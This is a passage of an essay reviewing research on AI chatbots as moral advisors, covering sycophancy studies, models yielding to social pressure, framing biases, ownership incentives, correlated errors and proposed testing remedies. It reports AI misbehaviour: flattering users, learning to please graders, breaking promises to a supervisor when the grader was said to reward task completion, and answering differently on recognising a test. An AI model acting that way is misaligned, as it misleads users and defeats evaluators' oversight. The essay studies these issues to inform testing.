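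A more serious limitation is that nobody received balanced advice. In the live chat, according to an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), one chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite, whatever the user had done. Some of the difference may have come from the disapproving chatbot making people feel guilty. A woman whose sister had behaved badly might have left ready to apologise even though she had done nothing wrong herself. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval. The experiments show that a chatbot's attitude affects whether people want to make up after a quarrel, but not how much a flattering chatbot reduces that wish compared with no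 chatbot.

### Giving way, and how the question is put

An advisor may give way to pressure on moral questions as readily when the pressure is towards the wrong answer as when it is towards the right one. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, asked nine models 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions, each with two possible answers. They compared each model's first answer with its answer when told, without a reason, that experts or most people favoured one option. On factual questions, the models corrected 40% of their wrong answers when the hint pointed to the right one, and abandoned 32% of their right answers when it pointed to the wrong one. On moral questions, both figures were 37%.

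Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't tell good moral pressure from bad. But the models' first answers to the moral questions matched the answer key only 50% of the time, the same as guessing. If a model's answers are unrelated to the key, a hint towards the key and a hint away from it have the same effect, because each contradicts the model's first answer. The model would then follow both kinds of hint at the same rate, even if it had moral views that the key failed to capture.

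How often the models changed their answers at all is easier to interpret. A bare appeal to opinion reversed more than a third of their moral answers. Telling the models to judge independently cut this share to about 17%, while asking them to reason before answering raised it to about 51%. Most of the models were small or fairly old. GPT-4o changed only about 14% of its moral answers, so stronger models may be harder to sway. But across all nine models, Kim and Flanigan found no clear link between ability and resistance to bad moral advice.

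The form of a question can change a language model's moral judgment. Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported in 2025 that language models show some human biases in moral decisions more strongly than people do. According to Kim and Flanigan's summary, these include omission bias, which means judging harm caused by acting more severely than equal harm caused by doing nothing, and a yes–no bias. A model that approves of a plan should answer yes when asked whether it approves and no when asked whether it opposes the plan, but models too often gave the same answer to both questions.

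Huang looked for the causes of this second bias in ten newer models, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million questions. Some models favored an answer because of a particular word or its place on the page. Several of the newest tended to choose the approving verdict whatever its label, a bias that a simple check with reversed questions would miss.

But the decisions the models stated in their own words agreed closely with their numerical ratings of the same options (a typical correlation of 0.87). The models seem to have fairly steady positions on these dilemmas, though yes-or-no questions can hide them. A user deciding whether to lend her brother money would probably do better to ask what she should consider than to ask, "Am I right to refuse?"

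### Training to please a grader

Developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model that has already learned to write. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If people give high scores to replies that flatter them, training on those scores will teach the model to flatter. Cheng and colleagues think this has probably already happened, because developers train models to satisfy users in the moment.

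A model might also learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and supplying it. As long as the grader rewards good advice, this model behaves like one that gives good advice for its own sake, so ordinary tests won't reveal the difference.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents claiming that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders valued honesty, and a second copy on documents claiming the reverse. Each copy was then given a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

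Late in the run, the model broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. Earlier in the run, the figures were 40% and 24%. Further training made the model's honesty depend much more on what the grader supposedly rewarded.

This is good evidence that training can cause the problem, but weak evidence of how common it is in public chatbots, which do go through safety training. The task also involved code rather than advice. In a moral advisor, the fault would be hard to spot, because the advice would be excellent whenever the model had signs that somebody was assessing it, but might be much worse when a lonely user asked for help.

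### What the owner gains

An advisor's owner decides what to train it for, what standing instructions to give it and when to replace it. Kirgis and colleagues point out that companies can change a model's behaviour quickly and without telling anyone. Companies also have a reason to make a model agreeable if people return to chatbots that take their side, whereas advice that helps a user make up with her sister may leave her with less need to talk to a chatbot.

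None of this shows that a company has deliberately made its moral advice worse to keep customers. Events in 2025 suggest that commercial pressure can both worsen and improve a model's behaviour. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that spring after people complained that it was too sycophantic. Kirgis and colleagues later tested GPT-4o and its successor, GPT-5, on the ordinary ChatGPT website and found about three times as much bad behaviour in GPT-4o. They note that the improvement followed public criticism and lawsuits. But GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply. According to news reports they cite, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after a backlash from users who found GPT-5 cold.

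Owners can have interests other than money. A government that ran a popular advisor might want citizens to think obedience is a virtue, and a church might want them to stay married. Users of an openly Catholic advisor, like the one Giubilini and Savulescu imagine, at least know what to expect. The owner's influence is more worrying when people believe the advisor is neutral.

### When change is an improvement

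An advisor whose values never changed would preserve the mistakes of the year it was built. One based on respectable British opinion in 1955 would probably have told a gay man to see a doctor. People who want advisors to be stable presumably don't want that, so the problem is to distinguish correction from drift.

When an advisor changes its answer or its values, it helps to ask what caused the change. If a user mentions that her sister had just lost her job, that is relevant information and the advisor ought to reconsider. But if she only says that all her friends agree with her, that is very little evidence about who was to blame. The same test works for new versions of the advisor. A company that changes its model because the old one encouraged delusions has a reason that people of nearly any moral view would accept. A change that nobody intended, or that happened because flattery scored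 well, could be an improvement only by luck.

Many changes are harder to judge. If a new version became much more critical of eating meat, some users would call it progress and others would call it propaganda, and no test could settle the matter for everyone. It would still be useful to know whether the company intended the change. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how they intend their models to behave, so outsiders can compare a model with its document. However, a model may not follow the document, and the company can also rewrite the document.

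### How drugs compare

A careful study of GPT-4o's moral advice may be of mainly historical interest by the time a journal publishes it, because the developer can change the model after people have started using it. A drug's chemistry doesn't change after a patient buys it, so a drug trial can remain useful for decades.

A drug's chemistry is constant, but its moral effects can vary a lot depending on the dose, the person, the setting and whether the patient keeps taking it. A woman who feels more generous on a tablet might find that the effect wears off, or that the tablet works differently after her divorce.

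The drug therefore has the advantage that its user and her doctor can usually see when the dose or her circumstances have changed. A software company controls the advisor and can change it without either of them noticing. But nobody can repair a drug remotely. If a tablet turned out to make people cruel to strangers, its maker would have to find everyone who had it, whereas a company could introduce or correct a similar fault in an advisor for all its users in an afternoon.

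### The same mistake a million times

Suppose a million people ask a million different friends the same moral question, and each friend independently has a 10% chance of giving bad advice. About 100,000 people will get bad advice, give or take a few hundred. If they all instead ask one advisor that gives everyone the same answer and also has a 10% chance of being wrong, most likely nobody gets bad advice, but there is a one in ten chance that all million do. The average number of mistakes is the same in both cases, but in the second the mistakes are perfectly correlated.

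Correlated mistakes are harder to notice. A woman who gets bad advice from one friend may hear something better from another. If both friends have asked the same chatbot, she hears the same mistake twice and takes the agreement as confirmation. Correlated mistakes are also more dangerous when people decide something together. In a referendum, 900,000 well-advised voters would outvote 100,000 badly advised ones, but if all million voters got the same bad advice, there would be no well-advised voters to outvote them.

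In practice, friends don't advise independently, because they read the same newspapers and grew up in the same towns. A chatbot doesn't give everyone the same answer either, partly because of randomness and partly because it adapts to each user. But adapting can lead it to make the same mistake with many users. If a husband and wife separately ask a sycophantic chatbot about the same quarrel, it may tell each of them that they are right, which makes it harder for either to apologise. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by October 2025, so even slight sycophancy could affect a very large number of quarrels.

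### Disclosure, second opinions and outside tests

The easiest remedy is for companies to disclose when they change a model and what they meant to change. Kirgis and colleagues think that outside tests can't be reliable without this, because the model people use tomorrow may differ from the one researchers tested today. Companies could also let users stay with an old version until someone has compared it with the new one, although those users would keep the old version's faults. Disclosure would help researchers and journalists more than most users, who are unlikely to read release notes before asking for advice about a divorce.

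Consulting several advisors protects well against a fault in one company's model, such as a bad update, but less well against faults that models share. Huang found that ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google largely agreed on how to rank the dilemmas, and Cheng and colleagues found widespread sycophancy across 11 models from several companies. Ayad and Mitra (2026), in *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, asked four models to judge 690 everyday conflicts. None refused, though one gave an explicit verdict about 65% of the time and the other three usually offered thoughts without one. A user with four chatbots would therefore get four answers and could pick the one she liked. A friend who knows her sister might give a better second opinion than another chatbot.

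Outside testing is the most promising remedy, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require tests for sycophancy before a model's release. One test is not enough because models keep changing, so *The Moral Consistency Pipeline* (2025) proposes continuous evaluation. Testers also need to know how much a model's answers vary when nothing has changed. Kaplan recommends that they first compare two sets of answers from the same model, so that they don't mistake randomness for drift.

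A model can also pass a test and behave differently in use. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then asked it questions unrelated to medicine. When the model reasoned before answering, its replies looked unaffected until 90% of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its replies got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times as often on the ChatGPT website as through the developer interface, which most researchers use. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognised a test and chose their answers accordingly. Testers should therefore use the public product, in each of its settings, with realistic questions.

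Testers would still have to decide what counts as good moral advice, but they could start by checking for consistency. A tester could describe a quarrel to the chatbot as the husband would, then describe the same events in a new conversation as the wife would. A chatbot that sided with whoever was typing would fail, and the testers would not have to agree about which spouse was to blame. They would need other tests too, because a chatbot that consistently favoured husbands would pass this one.
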